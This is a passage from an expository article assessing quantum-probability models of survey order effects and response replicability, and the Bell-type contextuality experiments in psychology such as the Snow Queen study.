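Boyer-Kassem and colleagues made all six pairwise comparisons between these four probabilities in each of the 72 data sets, with a strict correction for multiple tests. In 65 data sets at least one comparison was significant, which is enough to reject the model. The median number of significant comparisons was four out of six, and the Clinton poll had five.

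The seven data sets that passed do not favour one-dimensional models over a classical Bayesian model, which can describe them equally well because none shows a significant order effect. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues note that smaller samples tended to produce fewer rejections, and suggest repeating these seven surveys with more people.

Because the answers are pooled, the result rules out only a single set of axes shared by all respondents. The QQ equality avoids this problem because it adds joint probabilities without dividing by the number of people who gave the first answer.

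Passing the stricter test would not have shown that the process was quantum either. Kang considers respondents whose chance of switching from yes to no, or from no to yes, is fixed in advance. These respondents satisfy the QQ equality whatever their initial opinions only if the chance of switching is the same after either answer and in both orders. That condition is the same as the Grand Reciprocity equations, and a classical respondent who tosses a coin before the second answer meets it.

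The failure also removes a prediction that could have made the quantum model more informative. Wang and Busemeyer observe that in a plane, the similarity of A to B and of B to C would determine the similarity of A to C, and therefore the direction and size of the order effect for A and C. The surveys rule out a shared plane of this kind, and in a larger space the first two similarities don't determine the third.

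With larger subspaces, the model can satisfy the QQ equality and violate reciprocity, as the survey data do. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues accept this but ask modellers to say what the extra dimensions represent and to look for predictions beyond the data the dimensions were added to fit.

Projective models are constrained in any number of dimensions. For example, the similarity index cannot exceed 1, which sets a minimum rate of disagreement for two questions with very different ratings. The six data sets from 2013 all meet this requirement, with values between 0.55 and 0.86, but it is a loose one. Which pairs of tables a projective model can produce is still unknown, and Kang lists this as an open problem. A survey that passes the QQ test may therefore still have results that no projective model can fully reproduce.

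## Questions asked twice, as a test of distributivity

The Clinton and Gore poll put each question to a respondent once. Had the interviewer asked about Clinton again after asking about Gore, most people would surely have repeated their first answer. Khrennikov, Basieva, Dzhafarov and Busemeyer pointed out in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) that a projective model cannot predict that everyone will repeat their answer if the two questions also show an order effect. Busemeyer had helped to build the model, and Dzhafarov was one of its critics.

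Khrennikov and colleagues called the expected regularity response replicability, meaning that people repeat their answer to A even after answering B in between. They did not expect it of every question. Someone who wants a chocolate bar may no longer want it after being asked about losing weight. Replicability also fails in perception, where people cannot recognise a repeated item. In a 1962 experiment, observers judged which of two lights was brighter. When the left light was brighter, they said "left" 65 per cent of the time. When the same pair followed a "left" answer, they said "left" again only 73 per cent of the time. But for questions like "Is Bill Clinton honest?", Khrennikov and colleagues thought a change of answer within a minute would be bizarre, though they admitted that nobody had tested this.

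### The conflict with order effects

Under projective update, people always repeat an answer if asked again at once, but an incompatible question B can move the state out of the subspace for yes to A. In a plane, let θ be the angle between the lines for yes to A and yes to B. After a yes to A, the person can return to yes through either answer to B:

P(A repeated) = cos²θ × cos²θ + sin²θ × sin²θ

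In the earlier example with axes at 45 degrees, this is ¼ + ¼ = ½, so people would contradict themselves half the time, whatever their initial state. At 10 degrees they would repeat their answer 94 per cent of the time. They would always repeat it only at 0 or 90 degrees, where the questions are compatible.

An obvious reply is that people remember what they said and do not want to contradict themselves. Khrennikov and colleagues accept that this may be true but do not think it saves the model. If the theory's advocates use memory to explain why it fails here, they must also explain why memory does not interfere where the theory succeeds, and why ordinary psychological explanations could not replace the theory there too.

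A more general kind of quantum measurement, in which answers need not correspond to subspaces, does not help either, because Khrennikov and colleagues prove that if people always repeat their answer when immediately asked the same question again, the answers must correspond to subspaces.

### How many answers would have to change?

The conflict is exact, but it may be small in practice. The interference term gives a lower limit on the number of changes. The earlier formula for yes to B was 2u·v, where u = QPψ is the state after yes to A and yes to B, and v is the B part of the state's "not A" part. Since u already lies in B, u·v equals the inner product of u with the whole "not A" part of ψ. Only the "not A" part of u contributes to that product, and its squared length is the probability of answering yes to A, yes to B and then no to A. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two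 lengths, so this probability is at least I² / (4 × P(not A)), where I is the interference term. Adding the corresponding limits for the other ways of changing one's answer gives:

P(answer to A changes) ≥ I² / (2 × P(A) × P(not A))

In the 45-degree example, I is 0.20 and the model reaches the limit of 0.50. In the Clinton poll, Gore's rating fell from 76 to 67 per cent when the Clinton question came first, so the limit is just under 2 per cent.

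A projective model in a four-dimensional space made up of two planes can come close to that limit. In one plane, the lines for yes to Clinton and yes to Gore are 5.8 degrees apart. In the other, the lines for yes to Clinton and no to Gore are 6.4 degrees apart. With a suitable initial state, the model matches every figure in the poll to within 0.2 percentage points and predicts that only 2.1 per cent of respondents would change their answer about Clinton. The distributive law fails completely in this model, as it does for the two lines one degree apart, but so few answers would change that an interviewer would hardly notice.

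Ozawa and Khrennikov expect that errors in a replicability test would be too small to explain the order effects in existing polls. This is doubtful for the Clinton poll, because careless answers alone could produce changes at a rate of 2 per cent.

The pattern of changes would be more informative than their number. After a yes to A, the state vector lies in A, so it has no "not A" part. It is also the sum of its projections onto B and "not B", so the "not A" parts of those two projections must cancel and therefore have equal lengths. Under projective update, this means that half of the people who switch from yes to no about Clinton should have said yes to Gore in between, and half no. If the switches were random slips, about 92 per cent of these people should have said yes to Gore, since that was his share among those who had just said yes to Clinton. But only about one respondent in a hundred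 would switch in this direction, so the survey would need several thousand people.

### Replicability and distributivity in one state

The 2014 proof assumed that the result should survive small changes in the initial state. Ozawa and Khrennikov dropped this assumption. They prove that, under projective update, a person in a given state always repeats the earlier answer if and only if the distributive law holds in that state. The law holds when the state lies in the commutator, the span of the four cells.

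One direction is easy to prove. If the state is a sum of parts from the four cells, a yes to A removes the parts in the two "not A" cells, and the answer to B then removes one of the other two parts. The remaining part lies in A, so the person must say yes if asked A again.

For the other direction, suppose that a person in state ψ always repeats the answer to A.

1. After yes to A and yes to B, the unscaled state is QPψ. By Pythagoras, its squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of its A part and its "not A" part.
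2. The squared length of the "not A" part is the probability that the person now says no to A. Replicability makes it zero, so QPψ lies in A. It also lies in B, because the person has just said yes to B, and therefore lies in "A and B".
3. The same reasoning applies to the other three pairs of answers, each of which leaves a vector in the matching cell.
4. The yes and no parts of any vector add up to that vector, so the four vectors add up to ψ. Hence ψ is a sum of vectors from the four cells and lies in the commutator.

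The proof uses only the sequence A, B, A. An experimenter who finds perfect repetition in that sequence doesn't need to test B, A, B as well, because the theorem guarantees perfect repetition there too.

That state then has no order effect either, because the probability of each pair of answers is the squared length of ψ's component in the matching cell, whichever question comes first. So if people show an order effect and also always repeat their answers, answering does not project their state.

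### What a failed test would mean

If people change their answers, then according to Ozawa and Khrennikov either the distributive law fails in the state that the experimenter prepared, or answering does not update that state by projection. The second possibility includes every classical model in which B changes a person's opinion about A. The person asked about chocolate and then about weight can change their mind while reasoning by classical logic. Random error would also produce changes.

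If people always repeated their earlier answer when asked a question again, and question order still affected their answers, this would refute projective update. Changed answers, however, would establish non-distributive reasoning only if there were already good grounds for believing in projection. The QQ equality provides some grounds, but the repetition models in the previous section can satisfy it without projection.

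### The ABA experiment

Busemeyer and Wang reported the first direct test in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (2017). They asked 325 online workers in the United States about 12 pairs of issues that had shown order effects in earlier research, such as approval of President Obama and satisfaction with the state of the country. Participants answered A, then B, then A again on a slider from 0 to 100.

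Busemeyer and Wang wanted people to make a new judgement rather than recall the old one. The fine scale made an answer harder to remember, and participants also had to memorise a three-digit number with each of the first two answers. The repeated question had new wording, which reminded participants that they had just thought about the state of the country and asked what they thought "AT THIS MOMENT" about Obama.

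Many answers changed. Busemeyer and Wang calculated the standard deviation of each participant's changes over the 12 issues. It averaged about 10 points, with a quarter of participants below 3.5 and another quarter above 15.

They also tested a more specific prediction from an earlier quantum model of rating scales, in which an answer serves as an anchor that people adjust when they answer the next question. The model predicts that B disturbs the answer to A more when the two questions are less closely related. As predicted, the two ratings of A were more strongly correlated on issues where the ratings of A and B were more strongly correlated, and the correlation between these two measures across the 12 issues was 0.86. In 10 of the 12 pairs, the answer to B also correlated more strongly with the later answer to A than with the earlier one, as one would expect if people adjusted their answer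 to A towards their answer to B.

The experiment does not show whether B caused the changes. People can seldom put a slider back in exactly the same place, and classical test theory treats a rating as a fixed opinion plus random error. Busemeyer and Wang reply that this theory allows changes even when A is repeated immediately, whereas projection rules them out. But they did not test immediate repetition, because it would shorten the interval and, they feared, make answers easier to recall. Replacing B with an unrelated question could have kept the interval the same. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, concede that there is very little evidence even for immediate repetition.

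Random error could also explain much of the correlation of 0.86, because it lowers both the correlation between repeated answers to a question and that question's correlation with other questions. Suppose that people's true opinions on A and B correlate at 0.9. If error reduces the correlation between repeated answers to 0.9 for both questions, the observed correlation between A and B falls to 0.81. If error reduces the correlation between repeated answers to 0.7, the observed correlation between A and B falls to 0.63. Issues on which people answer less reliably would thus have lower values on both measures, even if answering B had no effect on answers to A.

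Small movements of a slider are also weak evidence about the original puzzle, which concerned yes-or-no answers. The quantum model predicts that at most 10 per cent of people would cross the midpoint of the scale, even for the least related issues. Busemeyer and Wang give this predicted maximum but no observed rate to compare with it.

Busemeyer and Wang say that the quantum prediction applies only if people judge A again rather than recall their first answer. This is a reasonable condition for a model of judgement, but it lets a defender of the model attribute any repeated answer to memory. The experiment tried to prevent recall, but participants remembered nearly all the numbers, so they could probably have remembered many of their answers too.

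### The dispute over the repeated question

Busemeyer's three co-authors from 2014 posted critical comments on the journal's website within six weeks, and Busemeyer and Wang posted a reply. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2020) list the exchange, including Khrennikov's "Modification of the A-question" and Dzhafarov's "Are they really the same, the two questions?", in *Modeling Combination of Question Order Effect, Response Replicability Effect, and QQ-Equality*.

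The new wording is a serious weakness. Replicability concerns the same question asked twice, but asking people to answer "given that you have just thought about" the country invites them to take B into account. A quantum modeller could represent the reworded question by a different subspace, and a classical modeller could treat it as a different question. The changed answers would then not be evidence about replicability.

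No repeat of the experiment seems to have settled the matter. In March 2025, *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* still counted only this one experiment, and treated replicability as a plausible feature of careful thought, not an established finding. Busemeyer and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, because some participants changed their answers and others repeated them.

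### Quantum instruments

If people do repeat their answers and also show order effects, projective update must be abandoned. Ozawa and Khrennikov replaced it with quantum instruments, which physicists have used since the 1970s because two devices can measure the same quantity and leave the system in different states. An instrument specifies the probabilities of the answers separately from the state after each answer.

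Their model gives each person an opinion on A, an opinion on B and one of three personality types. Everyone reports their current opinion truthfully. A steady person's opinions then stay as they were. A contrasting person changes their opinion on the other question, if necessary, to the opposite of the answer just given, and a matching person changes it to agree with that answer. The table shows what two people would say if they were of each type:

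| Type | Trusts both: Clinton, Gore, Clinton | Trusts both: Gore, Clinton, Gore | Trusts only Gore: Clinton, Gore, Clinton | Trusts only Gore: Gore, Clinton, Gore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes | no, yes, no | yes, no, yes |
| Contrasting | yes, no, yes | yes, no, yes | no, yes, no | yes, no, yes |
| Matching | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes | no, no, no | yes, yes, yes |

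Everyone gives the same answer when a question is repeated, because an answer changes only the opinion on the other question. Once the two opinions stand in the relation that the person's type requires, further answers don't change them. The order of the questions still matters, since a matching person who trusts only Gore says no to both if asked about Clinton first and yes to both if asked about Gore first.

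The QQ equality also holds. Contrasting people always give two different answers, matching people give the same answer to both questions, and steady people give the same pair of answers whichever question comes first. The share of people whose answers differ is therefore the same in both orders.

Ozawa and Khrennikov fitted the model to the Clinton poll, assuming that personality type is independent of opinion. They first changed each figure by less than 0.75 per cent of its value so that the figures satisfied the QQ equality exactly. The model then reproduced the adjusted figures with 60.5 per cent steady people, 6.7 per cent contrasting and 32.9 per cent matching. In this solution, 51.8 per cent of respondents trust both men, 1.6 per cent only Clinton, 24.3 per cent only Gore and 22.3 per cent neither.

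They regard these opinions as the genuine ones, with the order effect removed. The fit does not establish this, because the model has five adjustable numbers and two tables that satisfy the QQ equality contain only five independent percentages. The matching people also behave just like the third of respondents who repeated their first answer in the previous section's classical example. That example fitted the poll within sampling error, but with 48 per cent trusting both men rather than 52.

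The model cannot fit the poll on racial hostility. When each question was asked first, 42 per cent said yes to one and 46 per cent to the other, and these figures rose by a total of 22 points when the questions came second. In the model, the gains and losses from matching people cancel in this total, so only contrasting people can raise it. They raise it by twice their share of the population times 0.12, which is 1 − 0.42 − 0.46. Contrasting people always give two different answers, and only about a fifth of respondents did so, so the model allows a total rise of at most about 5 points. Ozawa and Khrennikov's more general version removes this limit by letting personality depend on opinion, but it has eleven adjustable parameters.

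Ozawa and Khrennikov obtained the QQ equality by choosing suitable rules for the three types, so quantum instruments do not predict it the way projective models do. Their model rules out any change of answer, so the changes in the ABA experiment count against it too, if they were real and B caused them.

### Order effects without failed distributivity

In the instrument model, the opinions on A and B are separate features of a person, and their projections commute. The distributive law therefore holds for every proposition about the two opinions, and each person belongs to one of four cells, like the office workers in the earlier example. The effects of answering do not commute, so answering A and then B can change a person differently from answering B and then A.

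In projective models, the two kinds of non-commutation always occur together, so an order effect seemed to show that the questions were incompatible. *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* separates them and says that the instrument model restores "mental realism" because it allows a person to have definite opinions on both questions at every moment.

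The rules for the three types do not use superposition. Ozawa and Khrennikov show that even if the model starts in a superposition, its predictions depend only on the probabilities of the twelve combinations of opinion and type. Someone could run the model with twelve labelled cards, choosing only the first card at random and following a rule for exchanging one card for another after each answer. Tull and Ozawa therefore cite the model as proof that a deterministic classical state-changing model can produce all these effects together.

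Ozawa and Khrennikov defend the quantum formalism as a convenient and well-developed way to calculate, and did not set out to show that classical models are inadequate. That is a fair reason to use the formalism, but it is not evidence about the logic of human thought. In 2022 they asked whether any poll would require a model with order effects, perfect replicability and incompatible questions. The Clinton poll does not require one, because their own model fits it with compatible questions.

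## What data could rule out every classical model

Ozawa and Khrennikov's twelve-card model is a classical account of one poll. In April 2026, Tull and Ozawa proved that a classical state-changing model exists for almost any data on successive answers to any number of questions. Order effects, interference and the conjunction fallacy therefore rule out classical Bayesian models, but not all classical models.

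### A classical model for any sequence of answers

The theorem's one condition is that later questions must not affect earlier answers. If 53 per cent of people say yes to Clinton before a question about Gore, 53 per cent must also say yes to Clinton before a question about anything else. Tull and Ozawa call this "no-signalling from the future", and it should hold if participants do not know what they will be asked next. The condition may have failed in the 2009 face task, since students attacked fewer narrow faces when they had to categorise the faces afterwards. A quantum model could not explain that result either, unless it assigned those students a different initial state of mind.

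In the classical model, a person's state is a record of the questions so far and the answers given. When the next question comes, the model draws an answer using the frequencies in the data:

P(next answer given the record) = P(record followed by that answer) / P(record)

Multiplying these fractions along a sequence cancels everything except the probability of the whole sequence, so the model reproduces the data exactly. The condition ensures that each record has a single probability, whichever question comes next.

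For two yes-or-no questions asked in both orders, three states are enough. In the Clinton and Gore poll, the chances of a yes are:

| Current state | Yes to Clinton | Yes to Gore |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet asked anything | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Last answer was yes | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Last answer was no | 0.11 | 0.38 |

A respondent who is asked about Clinton first says yes with probability 0.53, moves to the second row, and then says yes to Gore with probability 0.92. The product is 0.49, which matches the share of poll respondents who said yes to both in that order. With Gore first, the product is 0.76 × 0.74, or 0.56, which also matches the poll.

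If the interviewer asks about Clinton twice in a row, the model gives only a 0.74 chance that a yes will be followed by another yes, because it treats the last answer as an answer about Gore. Tull and Ozawa fix this with nine states, which record "yes", "no" or "not yet asked" separately for each man. People in the model then always repeat an answer they have already given, and the order effect remains, a combination that projective models cannot produce.

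### When a model only stores the data

The three-state model has six adjustable probabilities, as many as there are independent percentages in the poll's two tables, and it would fit any two tables equally well. It does not explain why an answer about Clinton affects the next one about Gore, and it predicts nothing about a third politician. When two questions are asked alternately, the number of states roughly doubles with each further answer, from 3 for two answers to 1,023 for ten. Tull and Ozawa accept that such models may be unsatisfactory, both as explanations and because they need so many parameters.

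They suggest that a quantum model could still be preferred for its simplicity if it explained a large data set with very few parameters. One pair of questions doesn't provide enough data to show this. The four-dimensional projective model that fitted the Clinton poll has five adjustable angles, only one fewer than the number of probabilities in the classical record, and the QQ equality accounts for the difference.

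With more questions, a projective model could use far fewer adjustable numbers than the classical record. Suppose a pollster takes ten questions and asks every pair in both orders. This gives 90 tables containing 190 independent percentages. There is one for each question in first place, and there are two for each table to describe how the second answer depends on the first. The classical record needs all 190. A projective model in four dimensions with real coordinates, in which each "yes" is a plane, has only 37 adjustable numbers. If it fitted all the tables well, the fit would be hard to attribute to the model's flexibility. A stronger test would be to fit the model to 60 tables and predict the other 30, which the classical record cannot do.

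The relevant comparison for the quantum model would be a classical state-changing model with few parameters, such as one in which a few attitudes determine the answers and some people repeat their earlier answers. Researchers have made few such comparisons. When quantum models were used to predict new face trials and unseen election estimates, interference contributed little to their accuracy.

Another way to favour quantum models is to restrict both the quantum and the classical models before comparing them. Tull and Ozawa observe that most of the literature tacitly does this by assuming that the probabilities of the answers determine how answering changes the state. The only classical models left are then Bayesian. This gives quantum models the advantage, but only because the restriction excludes classical models in which the mind changes when it answers.

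### Two questions at the same time

Physicists have a test that uses pairs of simultaneous measurements to exclude a large class of classical models, however many parameters the models have. In a psychological version, each participant considers two things and answers either question A or A′ about the first and either question B or B′ about the second.

Suppose each participant has an answer ready for all four questions, and no answer depends on which other question comes with it. If A matches B, B matches A′, and A′ matches B′, then A must match B′. So whenever A and B′ differ, at least one of the other three pairs must differ too:

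P(A, B′ differ) ≤ P(A, B differ) + P(A′, B differ) + P(A′, B′ differ)

This is one form of the Bell-CHSH inequality, named after John Bell and the four others who published it in 1969. It also holds if "match" replaces "differ" throughout, or if the pairs swap roles. Measurements on entangled particles violate it. At the largest violation that quantum theory allows, known as the Tsirelson bound, three of the pairs differ 15 per cent of the time and the fourth differs 85 per cent.

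A violation means little if one question influences the answer to the other. Suppose someone says yes to every question, except that they say no to B′ when it is paired with A. Their answers to A and B′ then always differ, and their answers in the other pairs never do. This gives the largest possible violation, but only because the person heard both questions and changed one answer accordingly. The case fails the no-signalling condition, which requires the share of yes answers to each question to be the same whichever question accompanies it. Here the share for B′ drops from 100 per cent to 0 when A replaces A′. Physicists can prevent such influence by placing two particles so far apart that no signal could travel between them in time, but psychologists cannot separate two questions put to the same person in this way.

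Data that satisfy no-signalling and violate the Bell-CHSH inequality still do not exclude every classical model. Suppose a person tosses a coin to answer one question and gives the same answer to the other, except that they give opposite answers to A and B′. Every question then receives 50 per cent yes answers in every pair, so no-signalling holds, but the answers violate the inequality. Tull and Ozawa prove that a classical model of this general kind, in which both questions act on one shared state, can reproduce any joint data that satisfy no-signalling. The inequality excludes only classical models in which each question acts on its own part of the mind, so an experimenter also needs reason to believe that these separate parts exist.

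### Claims from combined concepts

Diederik Aerts and colleagues have reported violations in the way people combine concepts. In one experiment, participants chose the two compass directions that best illustrated "two different wind directions". They chose the first from either north and south (A) or east and west (A′), and the second from either northeast and southwest (B) or southeast and northwest (B′).

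If the first option in each pair counts as yes, A and B′ match 82 per cent of the time in the results that Tull and Ozawa reproduce, while the other three combinations match 20, 20 and 18 per cent of the time. Since 82 exceeds the sum of the other three, 58, the inequality fails. The reason is that about four fifths of the participants in every condition chose directions 135 degrees apart rather than 45, presumably because those looked more different.

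The data also break no-signalling. Participants chose north 68 per cent of the time when the other choice was between northeast and southwest, but 59 per cent when it was between southeast and northwest. Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017), in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, point to a starker example from an experiment by Aerts, Gabora and Sozzo, in which people chose an animal and a matching sound. 86 per cent chose a tiger over a cat when the sounds were growling and whinnying, but 23 per cent did when they were snorting and meowing. No model with separate parts, classical or quantum, can fit such data, so Bell's theorem gives no reason to prefer a quantum one.

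Aerts replies that data can break the condition even when no signal has passed. His group proposes that people judge the combination as a whole, through what they call an entangled measurement. This reasonably describes how people think about a cat meowing, but it gives up the separate parts that Bell's theorem requires. Tull and Ozawa note that a classical model in which people judge combinations as wholes can reproduce any set of tables.

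### Correcting for direct influence

Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala developed Contextuality-by-Default to test whether data violate such inequalities by more than direct influence can explain. Ghose (2025) explains in *The Quantum Rashomon Effect as a Failure of Gluing* that the theory treats answers to the same question in two contexts as two different random variables. The choice between north and south is one variable when paired with the choice between northeast and southwest, and another when paired with the choice between southeast and northwest. North's share was 68 per cent in one context and 59 per cent in the other, so the two variables could agree at most 91 per cent of the time. The data are contextual if no single joint distribution can reproduce every observed table and also reach the maximum agreement for every question.

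When four questions are asked in pairs, the data are contextual if they exceed the Bell-CHSH limit by more than the total shift in the answer shares. The wind-direction data exceed the limit by 24 percentage points, but the shares shift by 9, 2, 17 and 6 points, or 34 in total, so direct influence is enough to explain the excess. In an experiment by Peter Bruza and colleagues on the ambiguous phrase "ring pen", the data exceed the limit by 30 points, but the total shift is 60.

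A similar bound applies to two questions asked in both orders, and Kang states it in terms of the QQ equality. The rate at which the two answers disagree may change between the orders by no more than the sum of the changes in the two ratings. In the Clinton poll, disagreement changed by 0.4 points and the ratings by about 15 in total. Data that obey the QQ equality always satisfy this bound, so the projective model's best-supported prediction, the equality itself, implies that polls lack the kind of contextuality that distinguishes entangled particles. Even the Rose and Jackson poll, which violated the equality by 15 points, stays within the bound, because the two ratings fell by 24 points in total.

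Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, checked 73 pairs of survey questions, including all those Wang and colleagues had used. Sixty-seven pairs were within the bound, and six exceeded it, five of them by amounts that chance could explain. The sixth exceeded it by about 3 points (p = 0.008 for the underlying difference), but 73 tests will produce at least one result below 0.01 by chance about half the time. They also found no contextuality in an experiment by Asano and others on an ambiguous drawing of a staircase, or in data on word combinations and perceptual matching. Their working hypothesis was that human behaviour is never contextual in this sense.

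A violation of the two-question bound would not have required quantum theory to explain it. For example, a person could toss a coin to choose the first answer, then give the same answer to the second question if A came first and the opposite answer if B came first. Every question would have a rating of 50 per cent in both positions, but the two answers would never disagree when A came first and would always disagree when B came first.

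### The Snow Queen experiment

Cervantes and Dzhafarov soon refuted the hypothesis with an experiment designed to make the violation as large as possible. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 1,799 completed the task. The screen described four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story: two beautiful ones, the kind Gerda and the evil Snow Queen, and two unattractive ones, the kind old Finn woman and the evil Troll. Each participant chose one of two characters and one of two characteristics, so that the two choices fitted together. Among those who chose correctly, the shares were:

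| | Beautiful or unattractive | Kind or evil |
|---|---|---|
| Gerda or the Troll | Gerda 89%, Troll 11% | Gerda 84%, Troll 16% |
| Snow Queen or old Finn woman | Snow Queen 84%, Finn woman 16% | Snow Queen 63%, Finn woman 37% |

If Gerda, the Snow Queen, "beautiful" and "kind" count as yes, the two choices always match in three of the conditions and never match in the fourth, since the Snow Queen is evil. This exceeds the Bell-CHSH limit by 100 points. The shares of participants choosing each option shift between conditions by 77 points in total, mostly because 84 per cent chose "kind" when the characters were Gerda and the Troll, but 37 per cent did when they were the other two. Subtracting these shifts leaves 23 points that direct influence cannot explain (99.99 per cent interval 11 to 33). Including the 8 per cent of participants who chose wrongly reduces the figure to 14 points, with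 an interval that only just excludes zero.

One criticism was that choosing a character is too different from choosing a characteristic. Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018), in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, answered it with six experiments in which the paired choices were of the same kind. All 6,192 participants took part in each experiment, advising a fictional Alice. In the first, Alice orders two of three possible courses and wants one to be high in calories and the other low. No fixed menu of three courses could satisfy this rule for every pair, because at least two of the courses would be both high or both low in calories.

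As in the Snow Queen experiment, obeying the rule exceeds the relevant limit by 100 points. The data are therefore contextual if the total shift in the shares is below 100:

| Experiment | Alice's rule | Total shift (points) | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | One high-calorie, one low-calorie | 32 | Yes |
| Clothes | One plain, one fancy | 28 | Yes |
| Presents | One expensive, one cheap | 23 | Yes |
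| Exercises | One hard, one easy | 39 | Yes |
| Directions | Two paths as similar as possible | 62 | Yes |
| Coloured figures | Two figures of similar colour | 149 | No |

### Does the design force the result?

Cervantes and Dzhafarov considered the objection that the instructions guarantee contextuality. They replied that moving each share in the Snow Queen table by 7 percentage points could have removed the contextuality, and that about two thirds of randomly generated sets of preferences would not be contextual. The coloured figures confirm that such experiments can turn out contextual or not.

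This defence rebuts the charge of mathematical necessity, but it leaves little for psychology to explain. The instructions produce the whole violation, and the participants' preferences can only reduce it. Basieva and colleagues point out that contextuality is greatest when people choose the two permitted combinations equally often, which a coin toss would achieve. Busemeyer made a related remark to Cervantes and Dzhafarov, that the "respondents" need not be people. Basieva and colleagues' software also rejected answers that broke Alice's rule, so every accepted answer followed it. They defend this on the grounds that nobody could tell an honest mistake from a refusal to cooperate.

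The results do not count against classical models either. Contextuality-by-Default uses only classical probability, and Basieva and colleagues describe a classical model that fits their first four experiments exactly. In the model, each participant has a wish for every course, such as soup, burger and cake. If the wishes for the two courses being chosen break Alice's rule, the participant picks one of the permitted combinations at random. The model has seven adjustable parameters to fit three percentages, so the fit is no evidence for it, but it shows that a conflict between wishes and a rule is enough to produce these results.

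Each participant saw only one pair of choices per experiment, so these results describe groups. The theory requires this design because someone who made all the choices would remember earlier ones, and their answers would form a joint distribution over all the choices. *True Contextuality in a Psychophysical Experiment* (2018) reports the first contextual data from individual people. A similar earlier experiment, with essentially the same stimuli, had shown no contextuality under two different analyses.

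### The missing experiment

Tull and Ozawa say that, to make a strong case against classical models, the two questions should plausibly concern separate parts of the mind, and the answers should satisfy no-signalling and violate the Bell-CHSH inequality. To support quantum theory, the violation should also stay within the Tsirelson bound. The Snow Queen data do not meet this last condition either, because their excess is larger than the 41 points that quantum theory allows.

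Tull and Ozawa tentatively suggest showing people a video and asking one of two questions about the sound ("Is it loud?" or "Is it far away?") and one of two about the image ("Is it red?" or "Is it natural?"). Ideally, the order in which people answered the two questions would not affect their answers, which would support the assumption of separate parts. Tull and Ozawa have no such data and regard no-signalling as perhaps the main obstacle, since the parts of a mind are so interconnected. If an experiment succeeded, a defender of classical models could still argue that the sound and the image share a single mental state, but would then have to explain why neither question affected how often people said yes to the other.
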